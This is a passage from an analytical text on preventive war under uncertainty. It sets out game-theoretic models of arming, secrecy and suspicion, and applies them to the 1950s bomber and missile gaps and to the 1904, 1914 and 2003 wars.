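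Better intelligence makes war less likely, but not steadily. As ps rises from 0 to just under 0.75, the chance of war falls only from 75 to about 60 percent, and then it drops to zero. Below 0.75, the main benefit of better intelligence is that fewer of the wars are mistaken. The target also arms more often as detection improves, until it stops altogether. With these numbers, the rival is willing to attack without evidence only if it still thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the target is arming. When the rival's intelligence is good, finding no evidence lowers its suspicion more, so the target can arm more often before that suspicion reaches 50 percent.

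These percentages are not literal, because governments do not decide on war at random. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, doubts how realistic such random strategies are. A common defence is that the percentages represent each government's uncertainty about the other's decision, which may depend on domestic arguments that outsiders cannot follow. The basic reasoning does not depend on the exact figures. If a rival never attacked without proof, a state with a good chance of hiding its programme would arm.

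### When preventive war works better

In a longer version of the model, the two states can bargain indefinitely, and a preventive war stops the target from arming for a fixed number of periods. Debs and Monteiro call this number the war's effectiveness. A more effective war has three consequences that seem at first to conflict.

War becomes possible in more cases. A war that brings ten years of safety may be worth fighting even if one that brings a single year is not, because its losses are spread over a longer time. A rival that would have tolerated a weapons programme now has a reason to stop it.

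War becomes less likely where it was already possible. The target knows its rival is more ready to attack, so it arms less often and intelligence uncovers fewer programmes.

A larger share of the wars that do happen are mistaken attacks on states that were not arming. Fewer targets now arm, but the rival is as likely as before to attack after an empty report, because that likelihood depends on what the target would gain by arming and what the programme would cost.

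Lowering the cost of preventive war has the same effect in the basic model. If ps stays at 0.5 but the cost of preventive war is halved to 0.1, the target arms 40 percent of the time instead of 67 percent, while the rival still attacks after half of the empty reports. The chance of war falls from 67 to 60 percent, but the share of wars that are mistaken rises from a quarter to a half. Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain why powerful states may attack much weaker ones on ambiguous evidence, with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example.

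The rival could instead persuade the target not to arm by offering it more than its present strength would justify. But the larger the offer has to be, the more attractive the rival finds a war that would disarm the target without concessions. A more patient target demands more, because it places a higher value on the later years in which it would have had the weapons. In many repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, but Debs and Monteiro show that here no acceptable offer may exist even when both states are very patient.

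### What the model leaves out

In this model, a preventive war always stops the programme, at least for a time. If it had only an even chance of doing so, attacking a state that was certainly arming would save the rival 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is no more than the cost of war. With any lower chance of success, an attack would not be worthwhile, and the target could arm openly. When strikes are unreliable, the likely result is therefore an arms build-up rather than a war. A government that cannot tell whether a programme exists will often not know where its facilities are either, so poor intelligence may also make a strike less likely to work. Debs and Monteiro treat the quality of intelligence and the chance of success as separate, and may therefore overstate how often poor intelligence leads to war.

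In the model, evidence of arming is also always correct, so every mistaken war follows a report that found none. Real intelligence agencies sometimes find evidence of programmes that do not exist. A state that might be attacked because of a false report even if it did not arm would have less reason not to arm.

In these models, only one side can arm, although the rival might well respond by arming too rather than going to war. Fearon found that arms races between unequal rivals can end in either war or peace, and perhaps tend to become somewhat more dangerous as they go on. Letting both sides arm therefore does not clearly make war more or less likely.

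The most important omission from Debs and Monteiro's model, for capability trajectories, is progress. A programme that the rival does not stop succeeds in the next period, so the rival has to guess whether the target is arming, but never how far it has got. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, argue that real governments often know that a rival is arming but not when it will succeed. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, and Egypt knew about Israel's nuclear programme, long before either programme succeeded, but neither government knew when that would happen.

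### Guessing how far a programme has got

In Bas and Coe's model, one state already has a powerful new weapon and its rival is trying to get it. The rival has some chance of succeeding each year. The state with the weapon can fight a decisive war now or wait another year. While it waits, the most it can demand is everything in dispute. The shift in power is exogenous, because the rival never stops trying.

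War makes sense for the state with the weapon only if the shift in power would be larger than what the two sides together would lose by fighting. If it is larger, the decision also depends on how likely the shift is. Suppose that state would win with probability 0.9 now, that each side would lose 5 percent of the stake every year from the start of a war, and that both value next year at 90 percent of this year. If the rival's success would cut that probability to 0.5, attacking is better once the yearly chance of success passes about 6 percent. If it would cut the probability only to 0.7, the threshold is about 17 percent.

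A rival's programme usually becomes more likely to succeed as it advances, so a government may watch and wait before attacking. Waiting postpones the losses of war, but the rival may succeed sooner than expected. The rival has a reason to hide its progress even if everyone knows the programme exists, because a government that could follow every step would know when the programme was about to succeed and could attack at the last moment. If the government saw nothing, it would think success possible in many different years and not certain in any one of them, so the pressure to attack would never be as strong.

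Secrecy therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In Debs and Monteiro's, it causes wars, because openness would have deterred the rising state from arming. In Bas and Coe's, it can delay or prevent a war, because the rising state will continue its programme anyway and openness would only let its rival know when to strike. Which model fits a particular rivalry depends largely on whether a credible threat could make the rising state give up its programme.

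Bas and Coe apply their model to the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. Senior officials in the Truman administration seriously considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a small chance of a test in 1951 or 1952, but they tested one in 1949. The agencies had very little information about the Soviet programme and did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American one. Some analysts also wrongly believed that the United States had cornered the market in the necessary nuclear material.

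Historians usually explain the American decision not to attack by the cost of a war, for which the country was badly prepared, or by moral objections to killing millions of civilians. Bas and Coe reply that the United States took only two years to rearm after 1950, so it could have prepared earlier if it had seen any urgency. They suggest that officials thought they had time, but admit that they cannot tell from their model whether the cost alone would have prevented an attack. The United States clearly misread Soviet growth, and as a result it lost its monopoly without going to war.

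Bas and Coe use the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand as an example of a shift that did lead to war. European ships brought guns to some Maori tribes before others, and the tribes that had guns attacked those that did not. Bas and Coe argue that the tribes with guns knew their advantage would not last. But the events would also fit a simpler explanation, that muskets made conquest easy.

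Bas and Coe also consider the period before either state has a new weapon. If both know which weapon is coming and expect it to favour one of them, the other may attack before it arrives. If nobody knows what the next important technology will be, such a war is unlikely, because most new weapons change the balance of power only modestly.

### How suspicion grows without evidence

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty. One state can choose to develop nuclear weapons, and the other sees its efforts and progress imperfectly. Unless the two reach an agreement, the observing state watches the programme and attacks when success seems close. Chance largely determines whether the observing state discovers the programme's progress in time to strike or the programme succeeds earlier than expected.

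An early version of the model, written with Bas and included in Coe's dissertation, shows how a government can become more suspicious without receiving any bad news. The rival's bomb programme has to pass an early stage and then a late one. In one example, it has a 30 percent chance each year of completing the early stage and a 10 percent chance each year of completing the late one. If five years pass with no new intelligence and no bomb test, the observing state should put the chance that the programme has reached the late stage at about 77 percent. It may then attack, or prepare to. If new intelligence shows that the programme is still at the early stage, the crisis passes and suspicion starts to build again.

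How suspicious a government should be when no bomb appears depends on which stage of the work is hard. Suspicion stays lower if the late stage has a 50 percent chance of completion each year instead of 10, because a programme that reaches it will probably produce a bomb soon. The absence of a bomb is then good evidence that the programme is stuck at the early stage, and the estimate never rises above about 43 percent.

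Bas and Coe also describe some of the resulting wars as mistaken, but they mean something different from Debs and Monteiro. In Bas and Coe's model, the target really is trying to build a bomb, but the attacker overestimates how close it is to succeeding. Such a war is premature rather than groundless, since the attacker could have waited and might have learned more.

In the early version's computer simulations, an observing state with better intelligence is more willing to wait and fights fewer mistaken wars. But if its intelligence was poor to begin with, a small improvement can make the rival more likely to get the bomb, because the observing state waits longer in the hope of learning more. Slowing the rival's programme, for example by controlling exports of nuclear equipment, can have the same effect. The published article likewise concludes that delaying nuclear programmes or monitoring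 them better may sometimes encourage the spread of nuclear weapons.

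## The bomber gap and the missile gap in the declassified record

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American officials wanted to know how soon it could strike the United States, and with how many weapons. Their intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet forces twice in the next decade, first long-range bombers and then intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Americans called the supposed Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap. The agencies overstated what the Soviet Union already had, but their largest errors were in their forecasts of what it would have a few years later. The two scares helped drive an American arms build-up, and the missile gap made several crises more dangerous, but neither led to war.

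Much of the evidence comes from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgments of the US intelligence agencies. The CIA director submitted them, and the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department contributed. An agency that disagreed could put its own figures in a footnote, so the declassified texts show how differently the agencies interpreted much the same information.

### The bomber gap

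In April 1954, American air attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show and counted between 12 and 20 jet bombers of a new type, which American officials called the Bison. Air Force analysts reasoned that if that many were flying, the factory had probably finished 25 to 40. On 13 July 1955, at the annual Aviation Day display, the attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. The analysts again assumed that about twice as many existed, and concluded that the factory was building them much faster than they had thought.

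The journalist Fred Kaplan describes these sightings in a history of nuclear strategy, one chapter of which appears in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. According to Kaplan, the flyovers mostly seemed to confirm a forecast analysts were already building from other material. All the Bisons came from one factory at Fili, in Moscow, and analysts knew its floor space from German reconnaissance photographs taken during the Second World War. They assumed that the factory worked two shifts, that its output would rise as fast as it had in American aircraft plants, and that a second factory would follow. They also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. The factory calculations produced a similar number, and the 1956 NIE predicted 500 bombers within four or five years.

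The historian Tim Naftali told the panel at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Soviets had fooled the attachés in 1955 by flying the same planes past them several times in a long loop. Kaplan writes only that some intelligence analysts later suspected this and that nobody has confirmed it. Even if the trick took place, it added at most a couple of dozen aircraft to the count. The rest of the overestimate came from the analysts' assumptions about the factory.

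The CIA's economists found the mistake, although the military services were supposed to do all the analysis of Soviet forces. The economists estimated Soviet military spending, which entitled them to the data on bombers. They studied long-range photographs of the planes at Fili and saw that the tail numbers ended in runs such as 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each plane had left the factory. Planes 24 and 31 had left about as far apart in time as planes 22 and 24, so the factory could hardly have built the missing planes in between. The economists concluded that it was making Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force forecast assumed batches of ten.

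The Air Force replied that the sample was small and that not having seen a plane did not prove it did not exist. It also had an interest in the answer, because a large Soviet bomber force justified a large American one. But its objection was a reasonable one, and the same problem came up again with missiles. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, credits the CIA's work on aircraft production, together with photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, with deflating the bomber gap by 1958. Garthoff compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union eventually built:

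| Aircraft | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (forecasts of 1955–57) | no more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| Tankers for refuelling in the air | 850 by 1959 (forecast of 1954) | about 70 |

The CIA's later *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) gave a consistent count of 180 to 205 heavy bombers and tankers. Garthoff notes that from 1954 to 1957 American analysts underestimated, rather than exaggerated, Soviet medium bombers, which did not have the range to attack most of the United States.

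### A number chosen arbitrarily

Until the spring of 1957, the NIEs predicted that the Soviet Union would have its first usable ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. American agencies then moved their predicted date about two years earlier. In December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) predicted that trained units would have up to 10 prototype missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. A briefing the next day, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), dated the 500 missiles to between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Some later accounts, including Garthoff's, give only the early part of that range.

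The analysts "selected arbitrarily" a force of 500 missiles on 50 sites to see whether the Soviet economy could support it. They had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned to build that many. They calculated that factories would need to make more than 700 missiles, to allow for tests and spares, with production peaking at about 40 a month. The launch sites would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, and the launch and control crews would need about 28,000 men. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could afford this. At the time, they knew of only four launches from the new Soviet test range at Tyuratam, two of which had carried satellites.

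This was a calculation of what the Soviet Union could do, but the wording made it easy to read as a prediction. The estimate's first conclusion was that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible." A footnote on the same page defined a substantial operational capability, again arbitrarily, as 500 missiles. A reader who put the two together would think Soviet leaders were aiming for 500. Kaplan suspects that Air Force analysts took the 500 from the discredited bomber forecast and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs." The numbers match, but the estimate does not show where the figure came from.

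In August 1958, the agencies moved the dates back slightly. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first ten missiles during 1959 and could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. It warned again in a footnote that these numbers did not represent probable Soviet stockpiles.

### Forecasts without evidence of deployment

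By then the forecasts were hard to reconcile with the pace of Soviet testing. Radar and other equipment along the Soviet border could detect missile tests, and by the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM firings. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, thought that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He concluded that the CIA must be missing tests and took his case to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force. An interagency committee looked for the missing tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles as ICBMs. Lanphier was right that a missile needed many tests before it was ready, but the low count also supported the opposite conclusion, that the Soviet Union was not about to deploy hundreds of missiles.

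The agencies took that possibility more seriously in 1959. A panel of outside missile experts had expected the Soviet total to reach 30 to 40 tests by July, but when it met in August it learned of only 25 and concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. An NIE that November accepted this view but forecast no numbers. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), which the agencies approved in February, also rejected the idea of a crash programme and forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961.

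That was still far too many, because the analysts had replaced one assumption with another. They had previously asked only what Soviet industry could build, and now they also estimated how many missiles Soviet planners would want. They calculated how many it would take to destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, and judged that the Soviet Union wanted enough for "a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability." The Air Force thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority," and forecast 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later.

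In 1959, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960, his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, explaining that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators questioned Allen Dulles, the CIA director, for hours about why the "yardstick" had changed. The lower figures were closer to the truth, but critics of the administration saw them as a convenient adjustment.

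Dulles ordered a search of all the evidence. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which the agencies approved in August 1960, admitted that the agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was making ICBMs and could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. It set out three possible Soviet programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose the lowest, the CIA director the middle one and the Air Force the highest. The Army objected that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that treating it as a lack of evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation."

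The table compares each estimate's main forecast, and any separate Air Force figure, with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The mid-1961 figures in the August 1960 row come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The actual numbers and the June 1961 forecasts come from a once-secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in Bird and Bird.

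| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: main forecast | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: main forecast | Mid-1963: Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 (capacity) | 100–500 | – | 500 | – |
| August 1958 (capacity) | 100–500 | – | 500 | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
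| **Actual launchers** | **4** | | **91** | |

The Army and Navy estimates came closest to the actual number. In August 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 50 launchers in mid-1961, and in June 1961 they thought it had only "a few."

### How the missile gap closed

American intelligence could rule out a large Soviet missile force only by looking everywhere one could be. The U-2 photographed the test range at Tyuratam in August 1957, but its 24 flights over the Soviet Union left large areas uncovered. President Eisenhower, worried by Soviet protests and hoping for an arms control agreement, also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the missile gap controversy. On 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down Gary Powers's U-2, whose targets included the suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

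Satellites replaced U-2 flights over the Soviet Union in August 1960, when Corona, a secret American programme, returned its first usable film after repeated failures. That one mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, although in less detail. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. His report persuaded some analysts, but it was one man's word. Satellite photographs settled the matter that summer by showing what real missile sites looked like and that many of the suspected sites were not missile sites.

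In September, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate of current strength to 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies thought they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and the upper figure allowed for sites they might have missed. Even this was too high. By 1963, the CIA had concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM, the SS-6, on only four launchers.

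The SS-6 flew well, which helps explain why so many analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy a lot of them. But it was huge, needed elaborate launch facilities and used extremely cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile. American intelligence could measure the missile's performance but had no way to see this decision, which produced no launch sites to photograph and no tests to track on radar.

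### Why so many analysts made the same mistake

The mistake could not have happened without Soviet secrecy. The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no well-placed spies in its missile programme. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the NIEs, wrote that the agencies could be fairly confident in describing the Soviet missile, but had only "fragmentary and equivocal" evidence of how many there were. Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but the ICBM was too important to leave out, and American defence planners wanted figures.

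Khrushchev's boasts made this worse. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. The bargaining models predict that a weak state will exaggerate its strength when others cannot easily check it, and his claim convinced some experts. Parkinson and Potter report that a CIA paper that June accepted it as fact. The historian John Prados adds that the Soviets had recruited an American officer, William Whalen, who had access to the NIEs, so Khrushchev may have known what the agencies believed.

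Garthoff blames the agencies' high guesses, which secrecy does not explain, on a habit of worst-case estimating. Analysts thought underestimating the Soviet Union could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only mean buying more protection than the United States needed. They tended to choose the worst plausible case, without saying clearly that it differed from the most likely one. Garthoff points out that they also ignored how the Soviet Union might respond. A larger American force, built to meet an exaggerated threat, could give Soviet leaders a reason to build more missiles.

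The Air Force had a more obvious motive. It was competing with the Army and Navy for money, and a large Soviet missile force was its best argument for more bombers and missiles. Symington and other Democrats used the missile gap to attack Eisenhower, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Many of them had seen only the Air Force's figures. Most strategists at RAND, the Air Force's research institute, had also seen only those figures. They stopped receiving the full National Intelligence Estimates after 1958 and did not know that other agencies' estimates were much lower.

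Interests only partly explain the forecasts. The CIA had no missiles or bombers to pay for, yet its middle forecast for mid-1961 was still nearly 40 times too high. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but they also stood to gain if the Air Force lost its argument. Kaplan adds that the head of naval intelligence had doubted for years that the Soviets had really built an atomic bomb. The Navy's low missile forecast may therefore have been closer partly because the Navy underestimated Soviet engineers.

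British intelligence offers a better test of how much secrecy mattered, because British analysts had very similar raw information to the Americans, and perhaps the same. Their estimates of Soviet ICBMs between 1957 and 1961 were more accurate than the American ones. The Soviet Union hid the same facts from both countries, so the difference must have come largely from the assumptions analysts used to fill the gaps. However, British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain but not most of the United States, were relatively poor for most of the period. Analysts in both countries were slow to give up established views.

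American analysts' later forecasts of shorter-range Soviet missiles were too low. In September 1961, they expected the Soviet Union to reach 350 to 450 launchers in 1962 or 1963 and then stop. By October 1963, the CIA had identified about 675 launch positions and admitted it had difficulty understanding why the Soviets wanted so many. If analysts had always assumed the worst, they should have overestimated these missiles too. It seems more likely that they expected Soviet leaders to care most about the ability to strike the United States, and so forecast too many of the weapons that could do it and too few of those aimed at Europe.

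The missile gap was a case of private information, because only Soviet leaders knew how few ICBMs they had decided to build. But the size of the error came mostly from beliefs that American analysts held before they looked at the evidence. When the Soviets tested very few ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, Army and Navy took it as a sign of technical problems, while the Air Force concluded that the missile was finished and going into service. Photographs of the launch sites settled the argument where more evidence about testing would not have, although even then the Air Force held out for a higher figure.

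### Were the estimates to blame?

In 1968, the CIA asked Howard Stoertz to prepare a history of the missile gap that its director could use with the incoming administration. In his talking paper, which survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Stoertz conceded that the estimates "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, but argued that they contributed to the crisis without causing it. He blamed the effect of Soviet successes in missiles and space from 1957, and people who publicly compared the forecast of Soviet missiles with the number the United States planned to build. The agencies had neither made those comparisons nor published their estimates.

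Stoertz had worked on Soviet matters in the office that drafted the NIEs, so he was not a neutral witness. The argument that Sputnik would have alarmed Americans whatever the NIEs contained is right. But the claim of a missile gap required an estimate of Soviet missiles, and the agencies supplied it. Politicians and officers then quoted or leaked the figures without the footnotes describing them as arbitrary.

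### Arms, Berlin and Cuba

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and kept some in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. The United States was reacting to Sputnik and the Soviet missile test, which were real, as well as to the estimates. Its own missile programme was also less backward than it looked. The Atlas made its first successful flight on 17 December 1957 (*Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*), one week after the agencies agreed on the figure of 500 Soviet missiles. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and had more than the Soviet Union by 1961 at the latest.

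Khrushchev used his imaginary lead in the disputes over Berlin, where American, British and French troops held the western half of a city deep inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on Soviet terms. The boast about mass production came during that crisis. The Western allies jointly refused, and Khrushchev let the deadline pass, but he renewed the demand in 1961. That September, General Charles Cabell reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that the Soviet Union had taken steps to display its military strength and its readiness to use it.

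The missile gap made Soviet threats over Berlin harder to dismiss, though it did not create the dispute, which was about the future of Germany. Naftali points out that before reconnaissance satellites, a president who suspected a bluff could not prove it and would have taken a great risk by acting on the suspicion. Khrushchev still gained little, because the Western powers stayed in Berlin.

The bluff collapsed in the autumn of 1961. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop revealed in the *Washington Post* that the Soviet Union had "well under 50" ICBMs. On 21 October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States would still have at least as much striking power as the Soviet Union could use in attacking first.

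Some historians link this exposure to Khrushchev's decision the next year to put missiles in Cuba. They argue that he needed a quick way to make up for his shortage of ICBMs now that everyone knew about it. This is plausible because medium-range missiles could reach much of the United States from Cuba, and the CIA estimated in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for them. But Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba's government from an American invasion, and he might have sent the missiles for that reason alone. If the exposure did influence his decision, then the most dangerous result of the missile gap came after the Americans had corrected their mistake.

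### Why no war came

The models of hidden growth suggest that exaggerated forecasts like these are dangerous. If American leaders believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy their bombers on the ground, they had a motive to attack while the United States was still ahead. There are several compatible explanations for why they did not.

Nuclear deterrence is the most obvious explanation for why the United States did not attack, either when it feared falling behind or when it learned that it was far ahead. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders probably already thought they could devastate American and allied cities, so a preventive war could have been ruinous for the United States too. After the correction of 1961, the agencies still thought that the few Soviet ICBMs posed "a grave threat to a number of US urban areas," and the Soviet Union also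 had bombers, missile submarines and hundreds of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe.

American planners also expected the danger to be greatest in 1961 and then to fade as new missiles in protected sites came into service. They faced a few bad years rather than a permanent decline, and the United States could shorten those years by spending money instead of going to war. This would have been a good reason not to attack even if a war had been much less destructive.

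Soviet leaders, who were supposed to be about to strike, knew that their country was weak. Naftali says Soviet records show that they feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to win by striking first. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend less on conventional forces and more on consumers, and he exaggerated his missiles partly to cover the risk. Bluffing from that position was dangerous, but going to war would have been worse because it would have exposed the bluff at once. American analysts had misread the size of the Soviet force, but in August 1958 they restated their view that the Soviet Union did not intend to start a war deliberately.

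Eisenhower, who was president for most of the period, did not believe in the missile gap. In 1958 he asked an aide, General Andrew Goodpaster, what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the old forecasts had relied on a second factory that never existed and on false assumptions about production. Eisenhower also knew about the U-2 photographs, which he could not mention to critics such as Symington. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and may well have believed in it, but the estimate collapsed within eight months of his taking office. This weakens the missile gap as evidence that a government can believe a rival is about to overtake it and still keep the peace, because the officials and senators who believed in the gap most firmly could not order an attack.

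## Wars begun on misread strength or growth

Governments misjudged their rivals before the wars of 1904, 1914, 2003 and 2022, but those misjudgments did not necessarily cause the wars. American analysts misread Soviet growth for much of the 1950s, and no war followed. To blame a war on a wrong estimate, historians need to know what each government believed, how far that was from the truth, and why nobody corrected it. They also need to establish whether a correction would have prevented the war, which is harder.

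### Russia and Japan, 1904

In 1903, Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria, where both wanted influence. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise, but Russia conceded little, and in February 1904 Japan attacked. Fearon uses this war to illustrate how hidden strength can make bargaining fail.

Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which would draw resources away from Europe, but they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack and would have to settle for less. On 4 February, at the imperial council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put the odds of victory at even if Japan attacked immediately. Few senior Japanese officials were highly confident, and the navy asked for a two-week delay to improve its chances at sea.

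Fearon gives no figure for Russian confidence, but if it was 90 percent, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 140 percent. A settlement could then have satisfied both only if they expected the war to cost them, in total, more than 40 percent of the value of what they were disputing. This was mutual optimism in the ordinary sense, although only the Russians were very confident.

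Japan won the Russo-Japanese War, destroying a Russian fleet at Tsushima in May 1905 and gaining control of Korea. That result is hard to reconcile with the Russian view that Japan had almost no chance. Still, one victory cannot prove that the odds were even, and Japan was running short of money and men by the time it made peace.

Japan's advantage in information came partly from its intelligence service, which had a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in north-east Asia. Japanese planners used this to design their offensive. Japanese leaders also knew far more than the Russians about how well Japan's army, which had little experience of war, would fight after a decade of reform and training. Britain, Japan's new ally, understood Japanese strength better than the other European powers did, so an outsider could learn about it. But Japan could not give Russia the same access without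 losing part of its advantage.

Russian contempt for the Japanese military may have contributed to the error, along with Japanese secrecy. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, writes that many Russians felt this contempt, and suggests that deliberate Japanese secrecy may have encouraged it. It is hard to tell how much of the error came from each. Russian leaders also seem to have ignored the fact that Japan kept pressing its demands on a country that was supposed to be much stronger. A government that reasoned like the players in Fey and Ramsay's dice game would have been led from this to ask what Japan knew.

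Better information would probably have led to a settlement in 1903. Fearon reports that almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same. Whether a settlement would have lasted is less clear. Japan's chief of staff gave his country even odds only if it attacked immediately, and Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let it send more troops east. If Russian leaders had made concessions because Japan was strong in 1903, they might have wanted to take them back a few years later. Russia's misreading of Japan's strength helps explain why it would not make a better offer, but Japan may have refused to wait because it feared Russian growth.

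### Germany and Russia, 1914

German leaders in July 1914 thought Russia was probably not ready to fight but soon would be. Jagow, the foreign secretary, made both judgments in his letter about Russian "blustering." He expected that within a few years Russia would have far more soldiers, a new Baltic fleet and better military railways, while Germany's alliance grew weaker. Russia's Great Programme, a major rearmament plan, was due to finish in about 1917.

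Fearon points out that German leaders could fear this growth without expecting Russia to attack Germany. A stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and German and Austrian leaders worried that this would destabilise Austria-Hungary, which had a large Slavic population. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. But the promise would have been hard to monitor, and once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy anyway. Fearon thinks such a deal was so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

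Other Europeans shared German leaders' view that Russian power was growing. William Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987), a study of Russia's place in the balance of power before 1914, is a standard source on how European governments saw that growth. Russia's economy and army were in fact both expanding. The question is whether Russia would have become as dangerous as Jagow expected.

Russia's performance in the war seems to suggest that it would not have grown as strong as Germany forecast. Its armies invaded East Prussia sooner than German planners had expected, but were disastrously defeated at Tannenberg in August 1914. In 1915, Russia ran short of shells and lost Poland, and in 1917 the monarchy collapsed. But three years of war caused much of this weakness. A Russia that had spent those years at peace, completing its railways and training more men, would have been a stronger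 opponent. Historians can compare the American forecasts of Soviet missiles with what the Soviet Union built, because peace lasted beyond the forecast dates, but they cannot test the German forecast this way because war interrupted the predicted growth.

German leaders wrongly judged in 1914 that Russia would probably stay out of a war. Russian warnings did not change their minds because they took them for bluster. Bethmann, the German chancellor, worried that other governments would make the same mistake about Germany. On 26 July, the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia if war came. Bethmann told his assistant that Britain and France might promise to support Russia without really believing that mobilisation meant war for Germany, and might answer what they took for a German bluff with a "counterbluff." Bethmann understood why threats were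 hard to believe, but this did not help him judge the threats Germany received or make his own more convincing.

Fearon argues that fear of Russian growth did not cause the war by itself. German leaders accepted a serious risk that Russia would fight for Serbia, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped Russia would accept Austria's demands. Fear of decline made them more willing to take this risk, and they misjudged how large it was. If this is right, a believable warning early in July might have led Germany to restrain Austria.

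That conclusion depends on what German leaders wanted. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer argue that these leaders wanted the war, in which case a clearer warning might have changed little. Even leaders who preferred peace might have decided that if Russia was willing to fight over Serbia, it was better to fight in 1914 than in 1917. A believable warning could have corrected their mistake about Russia's willingness to fight, but it would not have reduced their fear of Russia's growing strength.

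### The United States and Iraq, 2003

The United States led an invasion of Iraq on 20 March 2003, arguing that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, was developing weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological weapons). After the invasion, it became clear that Iraq had no such weapons and no sustained programmes to build them. If the weapons were the main reason for the war, it was a mistaken preventive war.

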